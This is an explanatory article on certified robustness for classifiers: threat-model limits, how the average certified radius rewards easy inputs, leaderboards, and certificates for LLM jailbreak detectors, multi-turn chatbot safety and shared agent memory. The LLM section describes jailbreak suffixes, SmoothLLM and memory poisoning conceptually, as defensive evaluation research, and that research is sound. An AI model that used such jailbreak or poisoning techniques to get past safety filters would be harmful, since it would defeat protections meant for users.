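On an ImageNet picture, an L2 radius of 0.5 or even 1.0 does not cover an attacker who changes every value by one brightness step, which is about what it took to make a classifier label the panda a gibbon. Covering changes of up to 8/255 per value at this image size would require an L2 radius of 12.2. Randomized smoothing with the standard 100,000 samples reaches at most about 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2. The noise would then have a standard deviation more than three times the whole range from black to white, and no classifier could recognize much in such a picture.

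In the opposite direction the factor is 1, so an L-infinity certificate at 8/255 guarantees an L2 radius of only 8/255, or about 0.03, because an L2 attacker may put the whole change into one value. All of these figures are lower bounds, and the model may well be more robust in the second distance than the conversion shows. A buyer who cares about the second distance should ask for a proof in that distance.

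### When a larger radius is worse

A larger certified radius is not always better, although buyers will naturally assume it is. A large enough region around a picture also contains pictures of other things, and the certificate guarantees that the classifier will give those the original picture's label too.

Suppose a factory uses a classifier to find cracks in metal parts. A faint crack 20 pixels long and one pixel wide, which darkens each of the three colour values by 0.1, has an L2 size of √60 × 0.1, or about 0.77. If the classifier labels a photograph of a sound part "no crack" with a certified radius of 1.0, it is certain to miss that crack on the same part.

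*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls this excessive invariance and demonstrates it on MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits. For each of 100 test digits, a program found the closest picture of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within an L-infinity limit of 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. At least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37% of the program's digits and for 88% of the hand-altered digits at the same limit.

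The researchers then gave these pictures to a classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at 0.4. On the program's 100 pictures, it kept the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched what people saw only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 handmade pictures, it matched people 12% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing among ten digits. The proof behind the 87% is correct, but under the definition it uses, keeping the old label is a success even when people read the picture as a different digit.

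Undefended networks make this mistake less often than networks trained to resist attacks. When changes to the pictures were limited to 0.3, and counting only pictures where the change had altered people's answer, an undefended network matched the new answer 33% of the time, while a network trained to resist attacks of up to 0.3 never did.

A limit of 0.4 is extreme, since at 0.5 an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could hold certificates for two different digits. The limits for colour photographs are far smaller. Tramèr and colleagues needed an L2 change of 19 to replace a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, whereas the certified radii reported earlier for ImageNet ran from 0.5 to 3.0. Most certificates on photographs are therefore probably too small to cause much trouble of this kind, except with small objects like the crack,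 which take up so few pixels that a small L2 change can hide or add them. Training can also do harm at small radii. On MNIST, even networks trained for limits below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one on pictures whose meaning had changed.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding the ideal distance, which would solve this problem, is as hard as solving the original classification task. The ideal distance would always place a picture closer to others of the same class than to any picture of a different class, so anyone who had it could classify a new picture perfectly by looking up the nearest labelled example.

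### Stable and wrong

The people in that experiment supplied the right answers. Without those answers, a certificate shows only that a label is stable, as with the constant classifier from the first section. Cullen and colleagues state as a theorem that a certificate of any size may belong to a right or wrong label.

Cullen and colleagues point out that a certified radius, which researchers often describe as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, fits that description only if the input is clean and the label is right. If an attacker has already altered the input, the radius may instead be the distance back to the correct answer. Vo, Haq and colleagues found in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* that altered inputs can also receive large certificates, so checking for small radii won't reliably detect them. These certificates remain valid as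 statements about stability.

A vendor that puts a "certified" badge next to each result would invite users to read it as "correct". Cullen and colleagues think users can currently rely only on the absence of a certificate, which is a reason to look at an input more closely.

### Changes that the distance does not cover

Some changes that people barely notice are very large in both of the usual distances, L-infinity and L2. If a white line one pixel wide and 28 pixels tall moves one pixel to the right on a black background, its old column turns black and its new one turns white, so 56 values change by the full range. The change has an L-infinity size of 1.0, the maximum possible, and an L2 size of √56, or about 7.5. A small rotation has the same effect along every sharp edge. This is why Cullen and colleagues warn that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts.

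A patch, such as a sticker on a road sign, is outside the usual limits for a similar reason. On a CIFAR-10 picture, a patch of five by five pixels changes only 2.4% of the values, but it can change each of them completely, so its L2 size can be as large as 8.7.

Researchers can certify other kinds of change if they can describe them mathematically. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports on an annual contest between verifiers whose tasks include small camera movements in a room and handwritten digits that lean to one side. For the leaning digits, a second neural network generates the distorted pictures, and the verifier tries to cover everything this network can generate within a given region. If a person writes a slanted digit that the generator can't produce, the certificate doesn't apply to it.

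Certification is harder still for text. Changing one word turns "the refund is approved" into "the refund is refused", while "we have agreed to give you your money back" keeps the meaning but shares almost no words with the original. A limit on the number of changed words therefore allows the reversal and excludes the rewording, when it should do the opposite. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an open problem to find any region around a text that is both meaningful and small enough to check. A certificate against character changes is useful against typing errors and garbled text, but not against an attacker who can rephrase a request.

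### The test data

Even with a suitable threat model, the score depends on which inputs the seller tests. The competition's benchmarks include a traffic-sign classifier trained on German signs. It labelled 96% of the German test signs correctly, but only 88% of Belgian and 82% of Chinese signs, even though the developers had kept only the types of sign that also exist in Germany. Certified accuracy can never be higher than these natural accuracies on the same pictures, so a Chinese buyer could count on at most 82%, even if the seller had certified every German sign that the classifier got right. Cullen and colleagues likewise consider MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet too uniform for results to carry over reliably to other data.

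Sampling gives the seller another way to inflate the score. Because randomized smoothing is slow, evaluators often certify only a few hundred pictures. A certified accuracy of 49% on 500 pictures has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. A seller who quietly drew 20 random samples of 500 and published the best result could expect to report about 53% for the same model. Buyers can prevent this by drawing the sample themselves.

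Filtering has a larger effect. For one of the competition's image benchmarks, the task's organizers removed images on which a strong attack had succeeded and those a basic verifier could already certify. That makes sense in a contest between verifiers because it leaves the cases that distinguish them. But if a vendor reported the share of proofs on such a set as its model's certified accuracy, the figure would exclude the model's known failures.

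### Certifying a part of the product

The classifiers discussed so far are themselves the product. In most commercial software, the network that a verifier can handle is a small, sometimes tiny, part of a larger system. For example, one version of the competition's language task, safeNLP, deals with people who ask a chatbot whether it is a robot, and another deals with requests for medical advice.

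Each safeNLP problem starts with variants of one sentence of the relevant type, made by altering characters, altering words or rephrasing the whole sentence. The language model Sentence-BERT converts each variant into an embedding, a list of 30 numbers that represents its meaning. The verifier has to prove that a classifier gives the right label everywhere inside the smallest box in the 30-dimensional space that contains all these embeddings. The competition used 1,080 such problems, with a time limit of 20 seconds each.

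The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 units and two outputs, which makes 4,226 adjustable parameters. A language model with 8 billion parameters has nearly two million times as many. (Verifiers can handle more than this in other fields. The competition's largest image network has 138 million parameters, although some of the tasks for it let the attacker change only a single pixel.)

The box is a clever way to include rewording, which a limit on changed words can't do. But the proof covers only what happens after Sentence-BERT has encoded the sentence. If Sentence-BERT places a rewording of "are you a robot?" outside the box, the guarantee doesn't cover it, and the designers can't prove that this won't happen. They suggest using verified networks to screen the inputs to larger systems. This seems sensible, provided the seller doesn't advertise the larger system as verified.

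### What researchers have certified about large language models

Work from 2025 and 2026 goes beyond such tiny classifiers, but much of it still certifies a filter or another component. Most of this work addresses jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give a harmful answer its developer trained it to refuse.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies safety detectors, which decide whether a request is harmful. It adapts randomized smoothing to text by replacing random tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of adding noise to pixels. The certified radius is the number of token replacements the guarantee covers. For a detector built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, the average radius on a standard set of harmful requests was 2.02 tokens. For one built on Llama-3-8B, it was 6.41, in an easier setting where the attacker could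 change only a reserved stretch of text after the request. Both averages are well below the 20 tokens that Chen and colleagues consider enough for a suffix to make a harmful request look harmless.

A filter's guarantee partly carries over to the product. If the chatbot can't answer without the detector's approval, and the detector flags a request with a certified radius of 2, then the product will also block every version of that request with up to two replaced tokens. The guarantee doesn't cover requests that the detector misses in their original form, or harmful answers to innocent questions. It is fair to say that "a GPT-4o safety detector is certified to two tokens on average", but a careless edit can turn this into "GPT-4o is certified", which is false.

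Kezins and colleagues certified even less of the system, only the last layer of a filter. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each of three filters they had trained, recorded the numbers that reached the last layer, and drew boxes around them. Because the last layer only computes a weighted sum and converts it to a score, they could find the exact lowest score in a box by taking the worst end of the range for each number. All three filters failed because every configuration of boxes contained points that the filter would label harmless, and some of those points came from the toxic texts used to draw the boxes. The filter built on Llama-3.1-8B failed even though it had labelled 98.5% of a test set correctly.

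They also calculated a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, the share of toxic texts that the filter would catch under a statistical model of such texts. It was 90% for the filter built on GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT, an older language model. The figure for BERT rose to 100% when they lowered the score at which the filter raises an alarm. But at that threshold the filter also flagged 59 of the 100 harmless texts in the test set, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 70.5%. A seller could therefore get a perfect certified figure with a filter that blocks most of what customers write. A buyer who asks for the certified share of harmful texts should also ask for the rate of false alarms at the same threshold.

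The same pattern appears with AI agents that keep notes between sessions. *SMSR* (2026) proposes a certified defence for an agent's memory that assumes the attacker controls no more than a set number of the entries the agent might retrieve. In the system it describes, the agent writes a new entry after each interaction, and all users share the same memory. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on how well the operator limits what a single attacker can write, which the proof does not cover.

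Other work aims at the whole product, but needs stronger assumptions. SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. Many jailbreaks rely on a strange string of characters at the end of the prompt, which stops working when garbled. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives SmoothLLM's certificate, a formula for the probability that the defence succeeds. The formula assumes that the attacker's string always fails once k or more of its characters have changed.

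That is an assumption about the attack, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that it rarely holds. In their experiments, attacks became less successful as more characters changed, but the success rate didn't drop to zero. For one common attack on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

success rate = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

They then consider an organization that wants the defence to succeed at least 95% of the time and can tolerate garbled attacks succeeding 5% of the time. The curve falls below 5% at k = 6, and ten copies of each prompt are enough to reach 95%. A 1% tolerance would have been unachievable because the curve never falls below 1.3%.

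This is more realistic than the original assumption, but the result is closer to a forecast than to a certificate, because it holds only for attacks that fade as the measured ones did. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that a second attack they tested, which uses ordinary language, would require a higher k. The proof would not apply to a jailbreak that survives typing errors.

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for named commercial models over whole conversations. These are difficult to certify because the risks accumulate. If a model has at least a 95% probability of staying safe in each turn, multiplying the per-turn probabilities guarantees only 60% over ten turns. The paper gets somewhat better bounds by grouping similar states of a conversation and estimating how likely the model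 is to stay safe within each group. For five turns, its lower bound on the probability that every answer is safe is 55% for GPT-4o and 51% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024. For ten turns, the bounds are 32% and 28%.

A certified safety figure for a well-known chatbot would be useful in marketing, so its conditions matter. The certificate assumes an attacker who can change up to five characters in a given message each turn but can't write their own messages. Real attacks over several turns usually begin with harmless questions and gradually become more harmful. When Liu and colleagues tried one such attack, GPT-4o stayed safe through five turns in 78% of trials. They find it encouraging that this is above the certified 55%, but acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover the attack. The 55% is also partly an estimate. The theorem requires the worst case over all safe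 states of a conversation, but the researchers estimated important quantities from samples and formed the groups from harmless conversations, which may not resemble the ones an attacker would create. "Safe" meant that an automatic check for refusals and forbidden keywords had found nothing wrong.

### Who should choose the threat model

There is still a good case for narrow threat models. They make claims specific enough to test. A single counterexample would refute the claim that no change of up to 2/255 alters the label of a given picture, whereas the claim that a model is "robust" is too vague to refute. Narrow threat models also allow comparison. In the verification competition, seven tools worked on networks and properties in shared file formats, which would be impossible if each developer defined attacks differently.

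Researchers can also extend these certificates. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) covers two kinds of change at once under a joint limit. Liu and colleagues' method would work with a measure of meaning instead of a count of characters, once someone can certify a single turn under that measure.

Buyers can also use narrow threat models to rule out models. A model that small changes easily fool will do no better against an attacker with more freedom, who can still make those same changes.

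Cullen and colleagues want researchers to optimize certificates for the threat that matters in the application, and to give credit for covering several kinds of change instead of for a larger radius in one. For a buyer, this means writing down the threat model before asking for bids, so that the seller doesn't choose it.

Collins Aerospace has shown what this might look like. It contributed a benchmark to the competition with networks that estimate, from in-flight sensor readings, how much longer an aircraft component will last. It also wrote the properties to be proved. Some are ordinary robustness properties, in which between 2 and 16 readings may be off by 5% to 40%. Others require the estimate to move in the right direction when the readings shift. A third group requires the estimate to fall within an expected range whenever the readings lie in certain ranges. A network that always gave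 the same estimate would pass the robustness properties, like the constant classifier, but it would fail the third group if any two of the expected ranges didn't overlap.

The factory with the cracked parts could likewise require that the label stay the same under the changes in lighting and camera position that occur on its production line, and that it change when a 20-pixel crack appears. The second requirement in effect sets a maximum certified radius for pictures of sound parts, and a seller competing on radius alone would have no reason to respect that maximum.

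With this repair, verifiers will probably return "unknown" more often on realistic properties than on the customary ones, so certified scores will look worse. Many buyers have no one who could write such a specification, and if each buyer writes its own, sellers have to run new proofs for every customer and nobody can compare the results. An industry association could make results comparable again by writing one specification for all crack detectors, but sellers would then design for that specification, as carmakers have done with crash tests.

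## How the average certified radius came to reward neglect of hard inputs

Researchers have already designed certified robustness methods to score well on a metric, even with no customers or advertising involved. The metric was the average certified radius (ACR), which counts misclassified inputs as zero. Sun and colleagues documented this in a study presented in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The problem came from averaging the radii. The certificates themselves were valid, and nobody had narrowed the threat model.

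### Why easy inputs dominate the average

For Sun and colleagues, p_A is in effect the share of an input's noisy copies that the base classifier labels correctly. An input is easy if its p_A is close to 1 and hard if it is below one half. The certified radius, σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A), grows slowly just above one half and very steeply near 1. The following table gives the radius gained from the same improvement in p_A at four different starting points, for σ = 1 and unlimited sampling:

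| p_A before and after | Gain in certified radius |
|---|---|
| 0.400 → 0.409 | 0 |
| 0.500 → 0.509 | 0.02 |
| 0.900 → 0.909 | 0.05 |
| 0.990 → 0.999 | 0.76 |

With the standard 100,000 samples, raising an input's p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases its certified radius from 2.3 to 3.0. Sun and colleagues point out that this adds as much to the average as raising another input's p_A from 0 to 0.76. In the extreme case, an improvement on an easy input counts over 1,000 times as much as the same improvement on a hard one. If a new training method raised an input's p_A from 0.10 to 0.45, the network would be much better at recognizing that input, but its ACR would stay the same.

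Easy inputs are not necessarily easier to improve, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 requires eliminating nine out of ten remaining errors, which may be hard. But the result may be worth less to a user than the average implies.

ACR is also the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so a percentage point of certified accuracy counts the same at a radius of 3.0 as at 0.1. That weighting would suit a buyer who expects all attack sizes up to the maximum to be equally common, but few buyers have reason to expect that.

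### A constant answer that beats a good classifier

Sun and colleagues illustrate the problem with two classifiers on a task with two equally common classes, with σ = 1 and α = 0.001. The first classifier always gives the same answer, so it is right on half of the inputs, with a p_A of 1, and wrong on the other half. The second is right on every input, with a p_A of 0.9. Their ACR depends on N, the number of noisy copies used to certify each input (the last row applies the same formula to the standard N):

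| N | Always the same answer | p_A = 0.9 on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

If all 50 copies get the same label, the lower confidence bound on p_A is 0.001^(1/50), or 0.871, which gives a radius of 1.13. The constant classifier gets this radius on half of the inputs, so its average is 0.565. Going from 50 to 100 copies helps the second classifier more, because its bound was further below its true p_A. But its radius cannot exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28, while the constant classifier's radius keeps growing. Beyond N = 200, the constant classifier always has the higher average.

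The difference is obvious from the classifiers' certified accuracy. With 100,000 copies, the second classifier has a certified accuracy of 100% at every radius up to about 1.26 and 0% beyond that, while the constant classifier has 50% at every radius up to 3.8.

Sun and colleagues also prove that a constant classifier can reach any ACR if N is large enough. But with ten equally common classes, σ = 0.5 and the standard N, its ACR is only 0.19. Reaching 0.562, which ordinary training on noisy pictures achieves on CIFAR-10, would take about 5 × 10²⁹ copies of each picture, so nobody could have set a CIFAR-10 record this way. The reversals in the table are a more realistic concern, because users with different computing budgets could rank the same two models differently.

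### How the average shaped the research

To find out how much ACR mattered, Sun and colleagues surveyed papers from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 and found 13 that proposed general-purpose smoothing methods and used the standard certification procedure. Ten of these customized the model and claimed a record. Eight of the ten reported ACR, and Sun and colleagues classed seven as basing their claim on ACR alone, meaning that certified accuracy had not improved at every radius. This criterion is strict, since a method that improved at nearly every radius would still be among the seven, but the other three papers did report improvements at every radius.

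Probably none of these researchers meant to neglect hard inputs. ACR is calculated by counting votes, which makes it unsuitable as a direct training target, so they usually trained for something else and measured ACR at the end. If researchers publish and build on methods that raise ACR, methods that favour easy inputs will tend to stay in use, whether or not anyone notices why they raise it.

Sun and colleagues checked for this bias in several published methods. They used the size of an input's gradient with respect to the network's parameters as a proxy for its influence on training. At σ = 0.5, easy inputs had gradients 0.45 times as large as those of hard inputs in a network trained on pictures with plain random noise. For CAT-RS, the published method with the highest ACR, the ratio was 4.28. A higher ratio did not always accompany a higher ACR, since the Consistency method had a lower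 ratio than SmoothAdv (0.78 against 1.00) but a higher ACR (0.72 against 0.68). The distribution of p_A is more direct evidence of the bias. Compared with plain noise training, the later methods left more CIFAR-10 pictures with a p_A near 1, but also more with a p_A near 0.

Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition model that has a high ACR but consistently fails to learn some difficult faces. The people it fails to recognize don't benefit from the large radii around other people's photographs.

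### Raising the score on purpose

If ACR mainly reflects performance on easy inputs, it should be possible to raise it by deliberately concentrating on them. Sun and colleagues tested this by making three changes to plain noise training on CIFAR-10:

1. Partway through training, they discarded every training picture whose p_A was below a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5. This removed 9% of the pictures at σ = 0.25, 20% at σ = 0.5 and 42% at σ = 1.0.
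2. They showed the network the easy pictures more often. Every ten rounds of training, they estimated each picture's certified radius from 16 noisy copies and used it to set how often the picture appeared, up to about 1.6 times the normal rate.
3. For copies that the network already labelled correctly, they searched for noise of the same overall size that would cause an error, and trained on that. They left the noise alone if it already caused an error, so this step gave no extra help with hard pictures.

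The results at σ = 0.5 include certified accuracy at four radii:

| Training method | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Plain noise with the three changes | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The altered method set a new record for ACR while correctly classifying 9.4 percentage points fewer unaltered pictures than plain noise training. Both can happen because ACR is the area under the curve. The altered method does worse than plain noise at radii below about 0.35, which lowers its ACR by just under 0.02, and better at all larger radii, which raises it by more than 0.21.

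The lead over CAT-RS is small. In three repeat runs at σ = 0.5, the altered method averaged 0.759, and at σ = 0.25 it averaged 0.561, slightly below the 0.562 of CAT-RS. The lead was clear only at σ = 1.0, with 0.843 against 0.815. But even a tie would mean that a few simple changes favouring easy inputs could match years of published progress. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues skipped the second change and recovered between 85% and 97% of the earlier gains in ACR, depending on σ.

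The study's own breakdown does not support blaming the discarded pictures for the fall in accuracy at σ = 0.5. When Sun and colleagues only discarded pictures, accuracy at radius zero was 68.4%, against 65.7% or 68.7% for plain noise training in two sets of results. When they used only the specially chosen noise, it fell to 63.4%. Adding the discarding step to the other two changes raised accuracy from 56.1% to 59.3%, perhaps because a network of limited size does better on the remaining pictures when it no longer has to fit those it can't learn. Discarding did more harm at σ = 1.0, where on its own it lowered accuracy at radius zero from 51.5% to 46.8%. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that ignoring hard training pictures always makes a model worse, but it does show that a developer can ignore a fifth of them for half of the training and still get a record score.

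### The progress was partly real

Sun and colleagues concede that the field made progress, because certified accuracy at large radii improved. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 1.5, CAT-RS certified 27.1% of the images, nearly three times as many as plain noise training did.

The progress looks even better under one of the alternatives they recommend. When everyone certifies with the same N and α, they suggest fixing a radius first and then comparing the best certified accuracy that each method reaches there with any σ. Applied to their CIFAR-10 results, this gives:

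| Radius | Plain noise, best σ | CAT-RS, best σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.25 | 66.7% | 68.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| 1.0 | 23.8% | 38.5% |
| 1.5 | 13.1% | 27.1% |
| 2.0 | 6.0% | 19.3% |

CAT-RS is behind only at radius zero. At a fixed σ, it trades accuracy on hard inputs for larger radii on easy ones, but a buyer who needs only a small radius can avoid much of that loss by choosing a smaller σ. On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, CAT-RS matched plain noise training at radius zero and beat it at every larger radius tested. ACR therefore misled researchers about where their methods were improving, but it did not lead them to methods that were worse for everyone. The main losers would be users who rarely face attacks and mostly need correct answers on ordinary inputs.

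### Publishing the whole distribution

For comparisons where N and α vary, Sun and colleagues recommend replacing ACR with the distribution of p_A over the test set, measured with a large N such as 100,000. One model is then better than another if, for every p between 0.5 and 1, its p_A is at least p on a larger share of test inputs.

The distribution also lets a buyer calculate, without running the model, what it would achieve on a smaller computing budget. For example, a company might want a radius of 0.5 on a small device that can process only 100 noisy copies per picture, with α = 0.01. At σ = 1.0, this requires a p_A of at least 0.81. In the distribution for Sun and colleagues' own model, 31.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures reach that level, so the company can expect about that certified accuracy, compared with 36.5% under the standard procedure. Researchers can also recover the distribution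 from the curves of certified accuracy that most papers already publish.

The disadvantage for a purchasing department is that often no model is best at every radius. At σ = 0.5, Sun and colleagues' model has the highest ACR of the models they compared, but the smallest share of inputs with a certified radius above any threshold between 0.5 and 0.75. Which model is better depends on the radius the buyer needs, so the buyer can't choose by a single number.

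The distribution also doesn't show which inputs are neglected. A model might do a little worse on all kinds of pictures or fail on nearly every picture of a cat. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) reports certified accuracy for the worst class and how much it varies across classes. These figures would expose the constant classifier, whose worst class has a certified accuracy of zero. They would help with the difficult faces only if the evaluators had sorted them into suitable groups.

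### Whether researchers have stopped using it

Some papers still relied on ACR after the study appeared. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a measure of "overall robustness across the entire test set" and claims a record of 2.886 on MNIST at σ = 1.0. They used 10,000 noisy copies per digit, which limits the radius to about 3.2, so their average is 90% of the maximum. But at a radius of 0.25, no version of their method certified more than 95.4% of the digits, while two older methods certified 99.0%. The paper reports these figures too, so a careful reader can see this weakness, which the ACR alone does not show.

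*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses ACR differently, to estimate how much radius a model loses when it processes fewer noisy copies. This use seems less risky because it compares a model with itself and gives nobody a reason to neglect hard inputs.

Several papers from 2026 use certified accuracy as their main measure. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) evaluates methods by certified accuracy at stated radii and by certification time, and Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, also compare certified accuracy radius by radius. These papers are too few to show that the whole field has changed, or that Sun and colleagues caused the change. Some researchers were avoiding ACR before their study.

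Certified accuracy at radius zero has a weakness too, because it counts tiny certificates in full, whereas ACR would give them little weight. *RRISE* reports a CIFAR-10 experiment in which a competing method scored higher than RRISE on this measure, 72.8% against 70.3%. But 68% of the competing method's test images had an estimated p_A between 0.5 and 0.75, only just high enough for a certificate, compared with 16% for RRISE. At the experiment's σ of 0.25, such images have certified radii below 0.17.

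*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports the median certified radius next to certified accuracy. A few very easy inputs can't pull up a median as they can an average. But on one dataset, the median was 0.456, 0.913 and 1.826 as σ rose from 0.25 to 0.5 and 1.0. Each value is the largest radius that can be certified at that σ with 200 noisy copies and α = 0.001, so the median doubled because σ did.

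*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), by three of the researchers behind the ACR study, addresses the trade-off by letting the noise level, σ, vary from picture to picture. One smoothed classifier chooses σ and a second assigns the label. The certified radius is the smaller of the radii for the two decisions. The paper reports certified accuracy at each radius instead of ACR. In one version, the first classifier sends each picture to one of two specialist models, and the specialist for large radii is a model from the ACR study. A model that does badly on hard inputs can still be useful if another model handles those inputs.

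## What rankings of certified models select for

Public rankings of certified models use certified accuracy at a fixed limit, so they avoid ACR's bias towards easy inputs. But much of the gap between two entries can come from how thoroughly each team tuned its model, and making a model provable enough to rank near the top usually lowers its ordinary accuracy.

### Who keeps the rankings

The best-known ranking accompanies a survey that Li and colleagues published in 2023. It ranks papers by reported certified accuracy, with a separate list for each combination of test set, distance and limit. Anyone can propose an entry by editing a data file and submitting the change. The maintainers show preprints in grey. They accept statistical certificates only with at least 99.9% confidence, which matches the usual α of 0.001 in randomized smoothing.

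A model's place on these lists is based on a published claim, whereas the maintainers of RobustBench run a standard set of attacks on the models they rank. Comments next to the entries point out some problems. One list still ranks an entry fourth despite a comment that its certificates rule out only a switch to the runner-up class, when an attacker may accept any wrong class.

The lists are also out of date. Their newest entries come from 2024, and Mao and colleagues complain that the original benchmark gave 51% as the best result on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 when newer methods had passed 62%. Researchers still compare their results against it, as in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026). A vendor could truthfully advertise that its model beats the leaderboard while trailing current research.

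### The leading scores in 2026

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports the best results for ordinary ReLU networks under L-infinity limits. Its method, AD-CERT, starts with a "teacher" network trained only against attacks. A second network of the same design is then trained to give the same answers on attacked pictures as the teacher gives on the unaltered ones, while keeping its interval bounds narrow. At 8/255, SortNet, a 2022 design that limits the network's Lipschitz constant, still scores higher.

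*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has the best deterministic results for L2 limits. Its network uses layers that preserve distances, which keeps its Lipschitz constant at 1 or below, and scales up to two billion parameters. Most earlier networks of this kind had 32 million or fewer. Randomized smoothing does better at larger L2 radii, especially when a diffusion model (the kind of network that generates images) removes the noise from each noisy copy of the input before an ordinary classifier labels it. Carlini and others developed a version of this "denoised smoothing", and Sun and colleagues give scores for it in their work on dual smoothing.

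| Test set and limit | Certified accuracy | Natural accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 2/255 | 65.1% | 79.2% | AD-CERT |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 40.4% | 54.8% | SortNet |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.14 (36/255) | 81.7% | 92.7% | LipNeXt |
| ImageNet, L2 0.14 (36/255) | 41.2% | 57.0% | LipNeXt |
| ImageNet, L2 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% | LipNeXt |
| ImageNet, L2 1.0 | 52.4% | 74.4% | Denoised smoothing |
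| ImageNet, L2 1.5 | 34.8% | 74.4% | Denoised smoothing |

Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt model for each of the two radii, so a buyer cannot get both ImageNet scores in one product. Progress with deterministic certificates has been quick. Hu, Zou and colleagues first got fast deterministic certificates to work at this scale in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), and their network reached only 14.2% at radius 1.0.

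For three of these settings, the public lists have an older entry with a higher score: 68.2% at 2/255 for a smoothing method with extra unlabelled training pictures, 41.8% at 8/255 for SortNet with artificially generated training pictures, and 67% on ImageNet at L2 1.0 for another diffusion-based method. Whether these count as records depends on whether one allows extra data and statistical guarantees.

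Extra data can matter more than the method. On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, generated pictures raised the score of one LipNeXt network from 73.2% to 79.2%. The best earlier method with generated pictures had 78.3%, so the new design was worth 0.9 points and the pictures 6. (The 81.7% in the table comes from a network twice as large, also with generated pictures.)

A record also depends on which methods a paper compares. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at 1.5, both higher than any other method in its comparisons. But denoised smoothing has 34.8% on ImageNet at the same radius. CAT-RS, from the previous section, may do as well on CIFAR-10 at 0.75, since it certified 58.8% at 0.5 and 38.5% at 1.0.

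A ranking by percentage alone would also hide that the paper's certificates may not be comparable with others. The paper reports 8.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.25. The standard smoothing procedure would need about 10¹⁶ noisy copies of a picture to certify that radius, so the figure must come from a different kind of certificate.

### How a lead shrinks when everyone tunes

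CTBench, the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, is the most careful attempt to measure how much of the published progress is real. They put six certified training methods and two attack-based ones into one codebase, with the same seven-layer network and verifier, and tuned each method's settings systematically. They also fixed mistakes in how earlier code handled batch normalization, a step that rescales the numbers inside a network. For example, when a program split a batch of pictures into parts to save memory, it computed the scaling from each part instead of the whole batch. Finding such mistakes requires reading the code closely, which most researchers don't have time to do.

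Almost every method improved on its published score, and the old ones often improved the most. IBP, which trains with plain intervals, went from 52.85% to 55.99% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, while the newer MTL-IBP went from 63.24% to 64.41%. The table gives MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in percentage points (TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet):

| Test set and L-infinity limit | Lead in published figures | Lead in CTBench |
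|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 |

Most of the progress was real on CIFAR-10 at the small perturbation limit and on TinyImageNet, but it nearly vanished in the other three settings. At 8/255, the remaining lead is 13 images out of 10,000.

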